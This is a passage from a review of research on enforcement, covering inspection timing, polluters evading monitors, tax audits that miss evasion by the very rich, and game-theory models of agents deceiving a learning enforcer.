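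A single breakdown proves very little, so Mu and colleagues examined the monitor's record around 21 pollution alerts between 2007 and 2014. They found, as mentioned earlier, that it took a third fewer samples on alert days. The rules make this easy because a monitor can typically miss a quarter of its scheduled readings, about 22 days in every three months, without consequences, and the EPA ignores the missing days. In many states, the agency that runs the monitors also forecasts air quality.

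Mu and colleagues then extended the test to the rest of the country. Some monitors were bound to look suspicious by chance, so the researchers compared each monitor's behaviour on alert days with its behaviour on randomly chosen dates, and used statistical methods designed for large numbers of tests. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was violating the air standards.

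EPA officials suggested that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that, if so, the maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. Even if the officials are right about the motive, the record would be just as misleading.

A monitor that runs continuously can still miss pollution that the wind carries away from it. Sun (2025), in *Go with the Wind*, compared the daily emissions of American coal-fired power plants with wind direction. When the wind shifted by one standard deviation towards blowing pollution away from the nearest monitor, sulphur dioxide emissions rose by 0.8% and nitrogen oxide emissions by 0.4%. The plants burned no more fuel than usual but emitted more per unit of fuel, which suggests they were partly switching off their pollution controls.

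The response was stronger when the plant and the monitor were in the same state, and Sun found no significant response when they were in different states. The response was about half as large as the gap Zou found, and Sun suggests this may be because wind is harder to predict than dates on a printed calendar.

Sun could detect the pattern because instruments on each plant's chimneys send hourly readings to the government. So the EPA already had the evidence, but it uses the outdoor monitors to decide whether a county meets the standards.

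### When a known date is better

Inspections need not always be random. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a regulator that commits to an inspection policy and wants a firm to maintain its quality. If incentives are all that matter, the regulator should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit however long ago the last one was. If the firm knew the date, it would make an effort just before the inspection and relax afterwards. Restaurant inspectors usually arrive unannounced because a kitchen can be cleaned overnight.

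But a regulator may also want to know the firm's quality for its own sake, for instance to prevent an accident. An inspection soon after the last one reveals little, because not much will have changed. If the regulator mainly wants this information, and the firm needs little encouragement, regular inspections are best. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. When information and encouragement both matter, the best policy gives each firm a "holiday" after an inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms at once and the rest at random times.

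A holiday from inspection works in this model because quality changes slowly, so neglect during the holiday may still show up at the next inspection. But an illegal fish sale leaves nothing for a later inspection to find, so a fish vendor given such a holiday would sell hake every day.

The best timing can also depend on whether neglect makes a project last longer or end sooner. Suppose an investor funds a start-up and will withdraw if an inspection shows that the founder has been diverting the money. An honest founder has a 10% chance each day of a breakthrough that completes the project, while a dishonest one never finishes. If the investor schedules an inspection for day 10, there is a 35% chance that an honest founder will still be working then and the investor will have to pay for the inspection. If the investor instead tosses a coin to choose between day 5 and day 15, that chance rises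 to 40%. The inspection catches a dishonest founder either way, so the fixed date is cheaper.

Now suppose the agent is a bank that is supposed to control its risks. A careful bank survives, but a careless one has a 10% chance of collapsing each day. An inspection on day 10 has a 35% chance of reaching a careless bank before it collapses, compared with 40% if a coin toss decides between days 5 and 15. The random date is the greater threat, though the inspection costs the same. Both calculations assume that evidence of past neglect remains until the inspector arrives. If the agent could remove that evidence the day before a known inspection, the inspection would not deter neglect.

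An enforcer that cannot commit has another reason to publish its dates. When inspections are random, an agent can't tell whether the enforcer skipped one or none was due. In *Relational Enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) study a long relationship in which the agent stops making an effort if it catches the enforcer skipping an inspection. They find that regular inspections can then keep the agent working as hard as possible to comply, if lapses last long enough for occasional inspections to find them. Random inspections would be cheaper, but only for an enforcer that could commit to them. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest that enforcers could get closer to such commitment by having one body choose the inspections and another carry them out, with public records of both.

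In this model, an agent helps its enforcer by watching it closely. The enforcer keeps inspecting only because the agent would notice if it stopped.

### Announced crackdowns

An enforcer with too few inspectors can sometimes do better by announcing when it will use them. Suppose the enforcer in the running example can inspect only 10% of the time. Spreading its inspections evenly deters nobody, because the threshold for deterrence is 20%. If it announces a 21% inspection rate on 47% of days and no inspections on the others, the agent complies on nearly half of all days.

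The earlier staffing pattern, which created busy and quiet days, ruined deterrence because inspecting at the average rate of 30% every day would have deterred the agent. Concentrating inspections helps only when there are too few to deter violations everywhere.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of being caught. Fifty of the citizens have brown eyes and the rest have blue, and eye colour is unrelated to criminal tendencies. The police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone in the criminally inclined half commits a crime. If they announce that they will check all the brown-eyed people, only the criminally inclined people with blue eyes offend, and crime falls by half. The paper proves that the police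 never need to divide people into more than two groups, however people's temptations vary.

Some criminologists think crackdowns work because a show of force makes people overestimate the risk of being caught, even after the police have left. A well-informed agent would not make that mistake. The crackdowns in this model don't mislead anyone, because everyone knows exactly how likely a check is.

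Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders did something similar with speeding. They announced the place and approximate time of radar checks, which rotated between roads on a schedule fixed at least a month ahead. Eeckhout and colleagues used data on 6.5 million cars from 2000 to 2003 to compare speeding with and without an announced check. They estimated that spending slightly more on the checks would have saved lives worth about as much as the extra cost.

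Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, tested concentrated enforcement in a laboratory. Participants could take a safe 5 points or gamble on a "violation" that earned more if they escaped a sanction. They had to learn the probability of a sanction from experience. It was 60% throughout in some conditions, while in others it averaged 60% but varied with a colour that participants saw before choosing. The break-even probability in the table is the probability of a sanction at which both options earn the same on average.

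| Points without a sanction | Points with a sanction | Break-even probability | Effect of concentrating sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 75% | Fewer violations |
| 30 | −30 | 42% | No effect |
| 10 | −50 | 8% | More violations |

Concentration helped where 60% was too low to deter someone who cared only about average earnings, but did harm where 60% was far more than enough to deter them.

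The main condition is that people can't easily switch groups. Nobody in the example can change their eye colour, but a drunk driver who knows where the police are can take another road. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* reports a randomised trial of drink-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, while others rotated it among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, but fixed ones had no significant effect. The paper also reports clear evidence that drivers learned and responded strategically.

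### Agents that learn faster than the enforcer changes

Visiting less often protects an enforcer only from agents that learn slowly. In the earlier calculation, where inspections came 40% of the time, an agent that lost 10% of its fear with each inspection complied for about 17 occasions. If it learned ten times as fast, it would start violating after fewer than two. An agent that hired a former inspector might learn the method's weaknesses without seeing any inspections. Once an agent knows those weaknesses, inspecting it less often only makes it less likely to be caught.

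Okat's other recommendation, to vary the method at random, holds up better. Suppose fish inspectors have time to search behind the stall or to test whether frozen hake really dates from August, but not both. If they always search, vendors will freeze their fish. If they visit half the time and toss a coin on arrival to choose the method, a vendor faces a 25% chance of detection whether he hides the fish or freezes it. That is above the 20% threshold, so even a vendor who knows both methods can't do better than comply. However, the enforcer needs methods that together cover every way of evading detection, and a third way that defeats both would make the coin toss useless.

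Faster learning doesn't weaken announced crackdowns, which are designed for agents that already know the plan, or regular inspections of things that change slowly, such as the condition of an aircraft. An agent that can act quickly on what it knows does threaten these policies, because it can move its violations to another road or clean up for a day. The polluters in Zou's study could do this to some extent, although their response was small except when a county was close to breaking the rules.

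Fast learning by agents most weakens enforcers who rely on knowing something the agents don't. New York City combined records from several departments to predict which buildings landlords had illegally divided into smaller flats. Inspectors had found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13% of the buildings they visited, and with the predictions this rose to more than 70%.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models how such predictions affect deterrence. In the model, opportunities to break the rules come and go, and the enforcer learns about them only by inspecting. An enforcer that inspects only when the data suggest an inspection is worthwhile does no better in the long run than one that ignores the data, because it stops inspecting whenever the risk seems low and then can't tell when it rises.

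A more far-sighted enforcer also inspects to learn, so it inspects more than the immediate benefit would justify, and violations fall. Its desire for information therefore partly substitutes for a commitment to inspect. But the benefit disappears if agents can see the same record of past detections and work out what the enforcer currently believes. They then adjust to every change in its beliefs, and the enforcer's losses are the same whether it uses the data well, badly or not at all.

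The Chilean fish service now uses data from the trial to focus inspections on the markets where compliance was worst. Vendors in the other markets could probably work out that they are less likely to see an inspector. To keep them unsure whether one will come, the service would have to send some inspectors to markets where it doesn't expect to find any hake.

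## Whether audits find what skilled evaders hide

Unpredictable inspections deter fish vendors only if inspectors can find hidden fish. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the enforcer knows the probability of discovery. But an enforcer's records list only the violations its inspectors found. A tax authority that audits a thousand people and catches fifty can't tell from those figures whether fifty of the thousand cheated or five hundred did.

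Random audits solve only part of this problem, because an auditor can still overlook evasion on a return drawn by lot.

### What random audits found among the rich

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied 105,167 random audits of individual American tax returns for 2006 to 2013. The IRS deliberately sampled many high earners, so 12,003 of the audits covered people in the top 1%. (The researchers count honest mistakes as evasion.)

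Auditors found that Americans had failed to report 4.0% of their income overall. The rate was between 4% and 5% for most income groups but only 0.6% for the top 0.01%, which would mean that the richest people reported their income most honestly if the audits found all the unreported income.

Their sources of income make this hard to believe. In the bottom 99%, about 90% of income consists of wages and pensions, which employers and pension funds report to the IRS. In the top 0.01%, about two thirds comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources with much weaker reporting, so these people have more opportunity to cheat.

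The IRS's ordinary audits also point to more evasion than its random ones. They covered about 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and auditors recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if those who weren't audited evaded nothing, the group evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The random audits implied a figure below 0.05%.

### Hidden accounts abroad

In 2008, the US government began a crackdown on secret foreign bank accounts. It took banks to court for their customers' records, and from 2009 it let account holders confess, pay a penalty and avoid prosecution. Guyton and colleagues matched tax returns to 50,020 of those who confessed and to 31,752 people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011.

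Some of these people had been through a random audit before they came forward. In 98 cases, auditors had checked whether the person was reporting foreign accounts properly, and they had flagged a problem in fewer than five. That puts the discovery probability at about 4% or less. At 4%, an agent in the running example faces an expected sanction of 1 for a gain of 5, even if the enforcer audits it every time.

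The sample is small, and it is biased because people whose accounts the auditors found had nothing left to confess and so are missing from the list. But if auditors had found many such accounts, the results of all the random audits would include plenty of them among the rich. They include very few, while nearly 7% of the top 0.01% later appeared on one of the two lists.

Court records from 178 prosecuted cases show that the evader held the money through at least one shell company or trust in 78% of them, and through several in 35%. An auditor who had only the tax return and the taxpayer's own papers would have had little chance of finding the money.

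### Businesses that nobody examined

Much of the income of the very rich passes through partnerships and S corporations, a type of American company that pays no corporate income tax. The business works out its profit and tells each owner how much to declare. In random audits of owners, auditors usually checked that the owner had copied this figure correctly, but they examined the business itself for fewer than 5% of owners.

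In random audits of individual tax returns, the IRS found that people had left less than 5% of their income from businesses that file their own returns, such as S corporations, unreported. The figure was 37% for sole proprietorships, whose accounts are part of the owner's return. The IRS also randomly audited 4,515 S corporations for 2003 and 2004. Those auditors examined the companies' books and found that the companies had failed to report 19.5% of their net income, mostly by exaggerating deductions.

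Even these audits may have missed the most skilful evasion. Large S corporations generally under-reported by about 15%, but those with an owner in the top 0.1% under-reported by about 5%. Either these owners were more honest or they hid their evasion better.

To look for an answer, Guyton and colleagues studied a scheme called micro-captive insurance. A business owner pays "premiums" to an insurance company that the owner controls, usually in a place with no income tax, and deducts them from the business's profit. In 2016, the IRS ordered participants to identify themselves, and 12,874 S corporation owners did so. Participation was highest among high-income owners of large S corporations, the same group that had looked unusually honest. This supports the view that they were better at hiding evasion, but at most a few per cent of them used the scheme, so it can't explain the whole drop.

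### The corrected estimate

In the random audits, the top 1% accounted for 11.4% of all unreported income. Guyton and colleagues added estimates of what the auditors had missed. In their main estimate, they assumed that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, that they hid 95% of it and that it earned 6% a year, which gives about $60 billion of unreported income from foreign accounts. They also assumed that 20% of business income from partnerships and S corporations went unreported, regardless of how rich the owners were.

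The top 1%'s share of unreported income then rises to 33.0%. The share is 20.7% under more cautious assumptions and 44.2% under more aggressive ones. The first two rows of the table come from the study. The last two apply its estimates to the running example, where the discovery probability is the share of unreported income that auditors found.

| Top 1% of earners | Audits alone | Low estimate | Main estimate | High estimate |
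|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
| Share of their own income unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Rough discovery probability | 100% | 41% | 25% | 15% |
| Inspection rate needed | 20% | 49% | 81% | Not even 100% is enough |

An enforcer that trusted its audit results would think it needed to inspect 20% of the time, when it might need to inspect 80% of the time. The discovery probability in the table is also an average over simple and sophisticated evasion, so an agent that chose the method auditors were worst at finding would face a much lower probability of discovery.

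The range depends on the researchers' assumptions, and the truth could lie outside it. Some later evidence supports the main estimate for foreign accounts. Since 2014, foreign banks have had to report American customers to the IRS, and their reports for 2015 to 2018 show about $2 trillion in tax havens. That is roughly what $1,058 billion would have grown to by 2016 at 8% a year. The top 0.01% owned about 33% of the wealth that individuals and partnerships held there, close to the 36% in the main estimate.

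There is less evidence about partnerships. The last random audits of them covered 1982, when auditors found that 26% of income was missing.

### Why frequent audits can encourage hiding

Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a small change to Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion. A taxpayer with income y chooses how much of it, e, to hide from a tax at rate τ. The taxpayer can also pay a fixed cost κ for a scheme that makes detection less likely. A taxpayer who buys the scheme has an expected utility of

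(1 − p) × u((1 − τ)y + τe − κ) + p × u((1 − τ)y − θτe − κ),

where p is the probability of detection with the scheme, u is the utility of the money that remains and θ is the penalty as a multiple of the evaded tax. Without the scheme, κ disappears and p is higher.

The scheme costs the same whether it hides $10,000 or $10 million, much like the radar jammer in Stanley's argument. If people want to hide a similar share of their income however rich they are, the benefit grows with income, so the scheme is always worth buying above some level of income. That conclusion fails if people become so cautious as they get richer that the amount they want to hide stops growing, or if penalties are heavy enough to deter evasion even with the scheme.

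A version of the running example shows how audit rates matter. Suppose a taxpayer can evade in units that each gain 5 and risk a sanction of 25. The number of units available depends on the taxpayer's income. Audits find all open evasion, but a scheme that costs 20 in total cuts the chance that an audit finds the evasion to 20%.

| Audit rate | Average profit per unit of open evasion | Units at which the scheme becomes the best choice |
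|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.75 | More than 20 |
| 10% | 2.50 | More than 10 |
| 20% | 0 | More than 5 |
| 40% | −5.00 | More than 6.7 |

Someone who can evade only 3 units never buys the scheme, and complies once the audit rate rises above 20%. Someone who can evade 8 units does so without the scheme at an audit rate of 10%, and has a 10% chance of detection. At 40%, the same person buys the scheme and evades with an 8% chance of detection. Quadrupling the audit rate makes detection less likely, although the cost of the scheme cuts the evader's average profit from 20 to 4.

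The type of audit matters as much as the number. If specialist auditors could find 60% of what the scheme hides, each unit of concealed evasion would lose money at a 40% audit rate, and nobody would buy the scheme. Guyton and colleagues warn that better audits could lead people to buy more sophisticated schemes, if any exist.

The model also explains how random audits could make the rich look more honest than they are. Suppose a shopkeeper leaves 10% of her income off her tax return without disguising it, while an investor uses the scheme to hide 20% of his. On average, auditors will find 10% missing from the shopkeeper's income but only 4% from the investor's.

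The data fit the model, since the IRS audited the richest taxpayers most often and they were the most likely to use sophisticated schemes. But this doesn't show that the audits caused the hiding. Rich people also have better advisers and more income that is easy to hide, so they might have used the same schemes even if the IRS had audited everyone equally.

Some schemes work by making evasion hard to prove instead of hard to see. Taxpayers in the top 0.01% dispute more than half of the extra tax that auditors recommend, a much larger share than in the rest of the population. These disputes make audits of the rich more expensive. Guyton and colleagues show that an authority with a fixed budget will respond by auditing fewer rich people and possibly more poor ones.

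### Comparing one examiner with another

An enforcer can learn something about what it misses by comparing its own inspectors. In 1991 the economist Jonathan Feinstein published a method for doing this, now known as detection controlled estimation, which the IRS uses in its official estimates of unpaid tax. If auditors receive similar cases but some find much more evasion than others, the others must be missing some of it. The method estimates how much the authority would have found if its best auditors had handled every case.

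In a simple example from Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, one auditor in ten finds all evasion and the other nine each find 20% of it. Auditors find 28% on average, so the true total is about 3.6 times what they find. If the discovery probability in the running example were 28%, the enforcer would have to inspect at least 71% of the time.

For 2008 to 2013, auditors found that 3.8% of income was unreported, and the method's correction added another 6.9%. By this estimate, the auditors missed nearly two thirds of unreported income.

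The method assumes that the best auditors find everything. Suppose they find only half of the evasion, and the others find 10%. The best auditors still find five times as much as the rest, so the enforcer would calculate the same multiplier of 3.6 and the same discovery probability of 28%. The true probability would be 14%. At that rate, a sanction of 25 would not deter a gain of 5, even if the enforcer inspected every time.

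Comparing auditors can't reveal evasion that all of them miss. This was roughly the case with foreign accounts, since even a very thorough auditor could not find an account in a country that shared no records. The best auditors also had no routine way to examine a large partnership while auditing one of its owners. According to UNC Tax Center's *New research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers*, the official approach assumes that once the IRS has adjusted for auditors' skill, its audits either find nearly all evasion or miss the same proportion at every level of income.

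Comparing auditors can also overstate how much evasion they miss. If managers give the most suspicious returns to their best auditors, those auditors will find more evasion partly because there is more to find. Some of the auditors who look most thorough may simply be demanding tax that the law doesn't require. The official estimates can include these excess demands because they use what auditors first recommend, before taxpayers dispute it.

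### Confessions, leaks and planted violations

To find out what all its inspectors miss, an enforcer needs a list of violations from a source other than inspections, so it can check how many of them its inspectors had found. The amnesty for foreign accounts provided such a list, but it included only violations that people chose to disclose. Those who felt safest had the least reason to come forward, and they may have been the best at hiding. Checking inspectors against an amnesty list could therefore overstate the share of violations they find.

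Leaked records can expose evaders whether or not they choose to come forward. Researchers matched leaked records from HSBC's Swiss branch to tax data in Scandinavia and estimated that the wealthiest 0.01% of households owned 52% of the hidden wealth there. In the American sample of people who first reported an account between 2009 and 2011, the top 0.01% of earners owned 21%. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the Scandinavian ranking uses wealth and the American one uses income. The gap could mean that the richest Americans were less willing to come forward, or that HSBC's Swiss branch attracted unusually rich customers. A leak covers only the customers of one bank or law firm, and an enforcer can't arrange one when it needs the information.

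An enforcer can also plant violations, for instance by slipping 50 returns with false receipts into its auditors' normal work. If the auditors spot 45, their chance of catching that kind of false receipt is about 90%. No other method gives such a clear estimate, because the enforcer knows exactly how many violations there were. But the estimate applies only to tricks the testers thought of. An agent that knows more about concealment than the testers do will use a different trick, and the 90% figure will make the enforcer overconfident. Hiring former tax advisers to design the tests would help, although they know only the schemes they have seen.

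### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

In an early, March 2021 version of their paper, Guyton and colleagues estimated that people in the bottom half failed to report 7% of their income, and people in the top 1% more than 20%. Gerald Auten and David Splinter replied that May that the method exaggerated evasion at the top. According to an October response by Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter did not dispute that random audits miss a lot of evasion through foreign accounts and private businesses. The two sides disagreed about how much of this evasion there was and who was responsible for it.

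Auten and Splinter's main objection was to the paper's correction for auditors' skill, which multiplied the evasion found on each return by a standard figure, usually about 3.4. They pointed out that an auditor who found a lot of evasion had probably been thorough, so little remained to be found.

Reck and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which one auditor in ten is thorough. Suppose ten taxpayers each hide 100. The thorough auditor finds all 100 on one return, and the others find 20 on each of the other nine. Multiplying each amount found by 3.6 gives roughly the right total, 1,000, but it assigns about 360 to the taxpayer who was audited thoroughly and only about 70 to each of the others. He then looks much richer than he is and may wrongly appear in the top 1%.

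Auten and Splinter proposed multipliers that fell from 8, where auditors had found very little, to 1, where they had found the most. This lowered the estimated rate of evasion in the top 1%. Reck and colleagues replied that the standard multiplier also assigns too little to the other nine taxpayers, and may wrongly keep some of them out of the top 1%. They tried a range of falling multipliers. Applying these to each person's total income reduced estimated evasion at the top, as Auten and Splinter had found. Applying them separately to each type of income, which is closer to the official method, left it about the same or raised it. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the multipliers are applied, and the audit data can't show which way is right.

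The two sides also disagreed about what share of income private businesses (partnerships and S corporations) failed to report. Auten and Splinter thought 15% was a better estimate than 20%. An early analysis of the S corporation audits had given between 12% and 16%. Reck and colleagues explained that this analysis had divided the unreported income by the sum of profits and losses, with losses counted as positive numbers. Dividing by net income instead gave about 19%, before any adjustment for income the auditors had missed.

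Auten and Splinter were at least partly right. In a 2023 paper that now accompanies the study, Guyton and colleagues accept that the criticism identified "an important gap" in what researchers understood about the correction. They now divide the estimated total among income groups under three different assumptions, rather than multiplying the amounts on individual returns. Their main estimate, including the correction for auditors' skill, is now that people in the bottom 90% fail to report about 10% of their income and people in the top 1% about 17%. The difference between these groups is about half as large as in the 2021 version.

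The argument matters beyond tax enforcement because unreported income affects estimates of inequality. Auten and Splinter's research finds that the top 1%'s share of American income has risen much less since the 1960s than Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated. (Zucman is also one of Guyton's co-authors.) About a third of the difference comes from how Auten and Splinter treat unreported income. They assign around 18% of unreported income to the top 1% in every year, while Guyton and colleagues, after correcting for auditors' skill, estimate between 21.9% and 39.4% for 2006 to 2013.

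Splinter argues that the lower figure agrees with special audit studies, as quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (2020). In a later post there, *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), he notes that both sides think audit data imply little change in the top 1%'s share of income, but objects that his opponents' method raises that share by about 1.5 percentage points.

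Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2023) replied in *Comment on Auten and Splinter (2023)* that reported income has become much more concentrated at the top, so Auten and Splinter must assume that unobserved income has become much more equal to find little change overall. In a further comment, *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024) said that Auten and Splinter had mistakenly assigned a growing amount of untaxed partnership income to sole proprietors, who are much less rich than the partners who own it.

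Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on "Income Inequality in the United States*", found fault with both sides, although Reck also worked on the Guyton study. They argue that Auten and Splinter in effect assume that auditors are as good at detecting evasion by the top 1% as by everyone else. Since the 1980s, the rich have received more and more of their income through partnerships and S corporations, which these auditors rarely examine, so any error from this assumption has probably grown. Iselin and Reck estimate that the assumption understates the rise in the top 1%'s share by 0.46 percentage points. But they found that Piketty and colleagues' method adds about 0.6 points more than a simpler method would, because it moves too many people into the top 1%.

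The evidence on foreign accounts and private businesses makes it hard to defend the assumption that auditors detect evasion equally well at every income level. How much worse they do at the highest incomes is still uncertain. To measure this, the IRS would have to have specialists audit a random sample of rich taxpayers, tracing their foreign accounts and examining every business they own. The random audits of 2006 to 2013 did neither, because they followed the same procedures as routine audits of ordinary taxpayers.

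## Whether an enforcer can learn from behaviour the agent controls

Even if an enforcer's audits found every violation, it could not learn from them how much the agent gains from a violation, and it needs to know this to choose an inspection rate. The enforcer could try different rates and watch how the agent responds. But the agent may respond deceptively, so this method can mislead even an enforcer that sees every violation.

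Researchers have mostly studied the problem in security games, the model of guards and targets behind the hospital audits described earlier. Several algorithms let a defender work out an unknown attacker's payoffs from the targets it chooses. They assume the attacker always chooses the target that is best for it at the time.

### Two targets and one guard

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two targets, A and B, and a single guard. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. Neither side loses anything from a failed attack.

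A defender that knew all this would cover A three quarters of the time and B one quarter. Attacking either target would then be worth 3/4 to the attacker on average. If an indifferent attacker chooses the target the defender would prefer, as Maschler assumed, it attacks A, and the defender loses 1/4 on average.

Now suppose the defender has to learn the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker acts as if A were worth only 1. When the defender tries covering A 60% of the time, an honest attacker would still choose A and gain 1.2 on average. The deceptive attacker chooses B and gains only 0.6. The defender eventually concludes that the attacker values both targets equally, and covers each half the time.

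| | Honest responses | Faked responses |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of A and B | 3/4 and 1/4 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Defender's average payoff | −1/4 | −1/2 |
| Attacker's average payoff | 3/4 | 3/2 |

The false response cost the attacker 0.6 once. The deception then earns it an extra 0.75 on every later occasion.

### Why the defender ends up with its maximin strategy

Covering each target half the time is the defender's maximin strategy, since it limits the average loss to 1/2 whichever target the attacker chooses. The defender could have worked this out without knowing anything about the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, no deception serves the attacker better than one that leads the defender to a maximin strategy. The attacker can usually do this by acting as if the game were zero-sum, as though it wanted only to hurt the defender.

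In the example, the defender knows that even coverage limits its loss to 1/2. No false response can persuade it to cover the attacker's apparent choice less than half the time, because it would then expect to lose more than 1/2. Whatever the attacker pretends, it therefore ends up attacking a target that the defender covers at least half the time, and it can't make more than 3/2.

The defender gains nothing from trying to learn, and it loses twice as much as it would against an honest attacker. But it does no worse than if it had never tried, however much better the attacker understands the game.

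The floor depends on the attacker continuing to act as the type it imitates, where a type is a full set of payoffs. Gan and colleagues set aside attackers that later change their behaviour, because the change would expose the deception. An attacker that doesn't mind exposure can do more damage. Suppose it acts as if A were worth 1 and B worth 9. The defender would cover B 90% of the time and A only 10%, expecting to lose 0.1. If the attacker then switched to A, it would gain 2.7 on average and the defender would lose 0.9. The attacker gains only 0.1 per occasion while pretending, so the trick suits one that wants a single big success or can strike several times before the defender reacts. A defender that deliberately sticks to even coverage is safe from this too.

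### Policies that answer each apparent type

The deception works because the defender always plays the best response to the type it thinks it has identified. The defender can instead commit in advance to a policy that sets the coverage for each type the attacker might appear to be. The attacker knows this policy when it chooses which type to imitate.

In the example, suppose the defender covers A 50% of the time and B 49% whenever the attacker seems to value them equally. An attacker that really did value them equally would now choose B, so an imitator must also choose B. The imitator then gets 0.51 (the paper gives 1/2), less than the 0.75 it gets by responding honestly. If these are the only two possible types, the attacker does better to respond honestly, and the defender's loss falls back to 1/4. The policy adds only 0.01 to the defender's loss when the attacker really does value the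 targets equally.

The defender loses more under this policy when there are more possible types. Suppose some attackers value A at 1.5. A defender that believed it faced one would cover A 60% of the time and B 40%, and our attacker could gain 1.2 by imitating this type. The defender could again remove the incentive to imitate by covering B one percentage point less. But real attackers of this type would then choose B, and the defender would lose 0.61 to them instead of 0.4. Attackers that value the targets equally would also start imitating this type, because doing so would leave B less protected.

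Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds the best policy for security games with a finite list of possible attacker types. They judge a policy by the worst ratio between what the defender gets and what it would have got from an honest attacker of the same type. In simulations with randomly drawn types, a defender that ignored deception lost very little. It lost much more when the list always included an attacker with zero-sum payoffs, because every other type then had a useful type to imitate. The best policy recovered most of that loss.

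Finding the best policy is much harder in general. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that outside security games, no fast algorithm can come close to the best policy in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Small cases can still be easy. In one of the paper's examples, an agency patrols two conservation areas against two equally common types of poacher. If both types responded honestly, the agency's average payoff would be 0.25. One type gains by imitating the other, which lowers the average to 0. A policy that sends the imitated type to the other area raises it to 0.2475.

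### What deception can achieve in other games

Birmpas, Gan and colleagues extended the analysis to every finite game in which a leader commits and a follower responds (*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, 2020). They found that a follower can bring about an outcome by deception if and only if the outcome gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. Roughly, the follower responds to every other strategy in the way that hurts the leader most, until the leader settles on the one the follower wants. The follower can do this while acting consistently with a single set of false payoffs, and can compute the best set quickly.

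One of their examples amounts to bargaining over a sum of 1. The leader demands a share, and the follower either accepts or walks away. If walking away is worth 0.1 to the follower, the leader demands 0.9. But if the follower refuses every demand above 0.01, the leader learns to demand 0.01, and the follower keeps 0.99. The less walking away is worth to the follower, the larger the factor by which it gains from this strategy.

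A follower's deception can also help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Gan, Xu and colleagues describe a follower that acts as if it prefers mutual cooperation. This reassures the leader, who commits to cooperating, and each player gets −1 instead of −2.

In the running example, an agent that violates at every inspection rate the enforcer tries, in order to look impossible to deter, would fail under the enforcer's usual payoffs. The enforcer gains from inspecting a constant violator, so it would inspect every time.

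If a catch earned only 3, however, every inspection would lose money. An enforcer that thought the agent impossible to deter would then stop inspecting, and the agent would gain 5 on every occasion. To build this reputation, the agent must first accept losses. If the enforcer tested a 60% inspection rate for ten occasions, an agent that violated on all of them would lose an average of 100 in total, which it would recover after 20 occasions without inspections. An enforcer could defeat this trick by never giving up, but it would then waste inspections on any agent that really was impossible to deter.

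### Agents that do not know the enforcer's payoffs

These deceptions require the follower to know what the leader wants. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the follower can learn this even if it starts with no knowledge of the leader's payoffs. The follower pretends to have many different sets of payoffs and observes what the leader commits to against each one. The number of sets it must try to find the best deception grows only moderately with the size of the game.

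The leader has to treat every identity as a new follower. That is realistic for a website where anyone can open several accounts, and perhaps for a tax authority dealing with many small companies that secretly share an owner. An enforcer that knows who owns each company would be harder to probe in this way.

*Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) studies a leader that learns only from its own results, like an enforcer that tries several inspection plans and keeps whichever seems to work. The follower sees each of the leader's choices before responding. In the paper's example, each player has two actions, and the table lists the leader's payoff first.

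| | Follower plays 1 | Follower plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Leader plays 2 | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An honest follower always plays action 1. The leader learns that its own action 1 earns it 0.3 and action 2 earns it 0.2, so it settles on action 1 and the follower gets 0.1. Suppose the follower instead misleads the leader by playing action 2 whenever the leader plays action 1. The follower loses 0.05 each time it does this, but action 1 now seems to earn the leader only 0.1. The leader therefore settles on action 2, and the follower gets 1.

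In a simulated game where the leader and follower each had five actions and payoffs were random between 0 and 1, a follower that knew all the payoffs gained about 0.22 more per round by manipulating than by responding honestly. The follower also did better by manipulating when it had to learn the leader's payoffs from noisy observations.

Keeping its costs and priorities secret protects an enforcer only from agents that can't experiment. Yu and Chen argue that a follower with no information about the leader's payoffs can't manipulate and should respond honestly. But Chen and colleagues' follower never sees the leader's payoffs either, and infers what it needs from the leader's choices.

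### Waiting before using what the agent reveals

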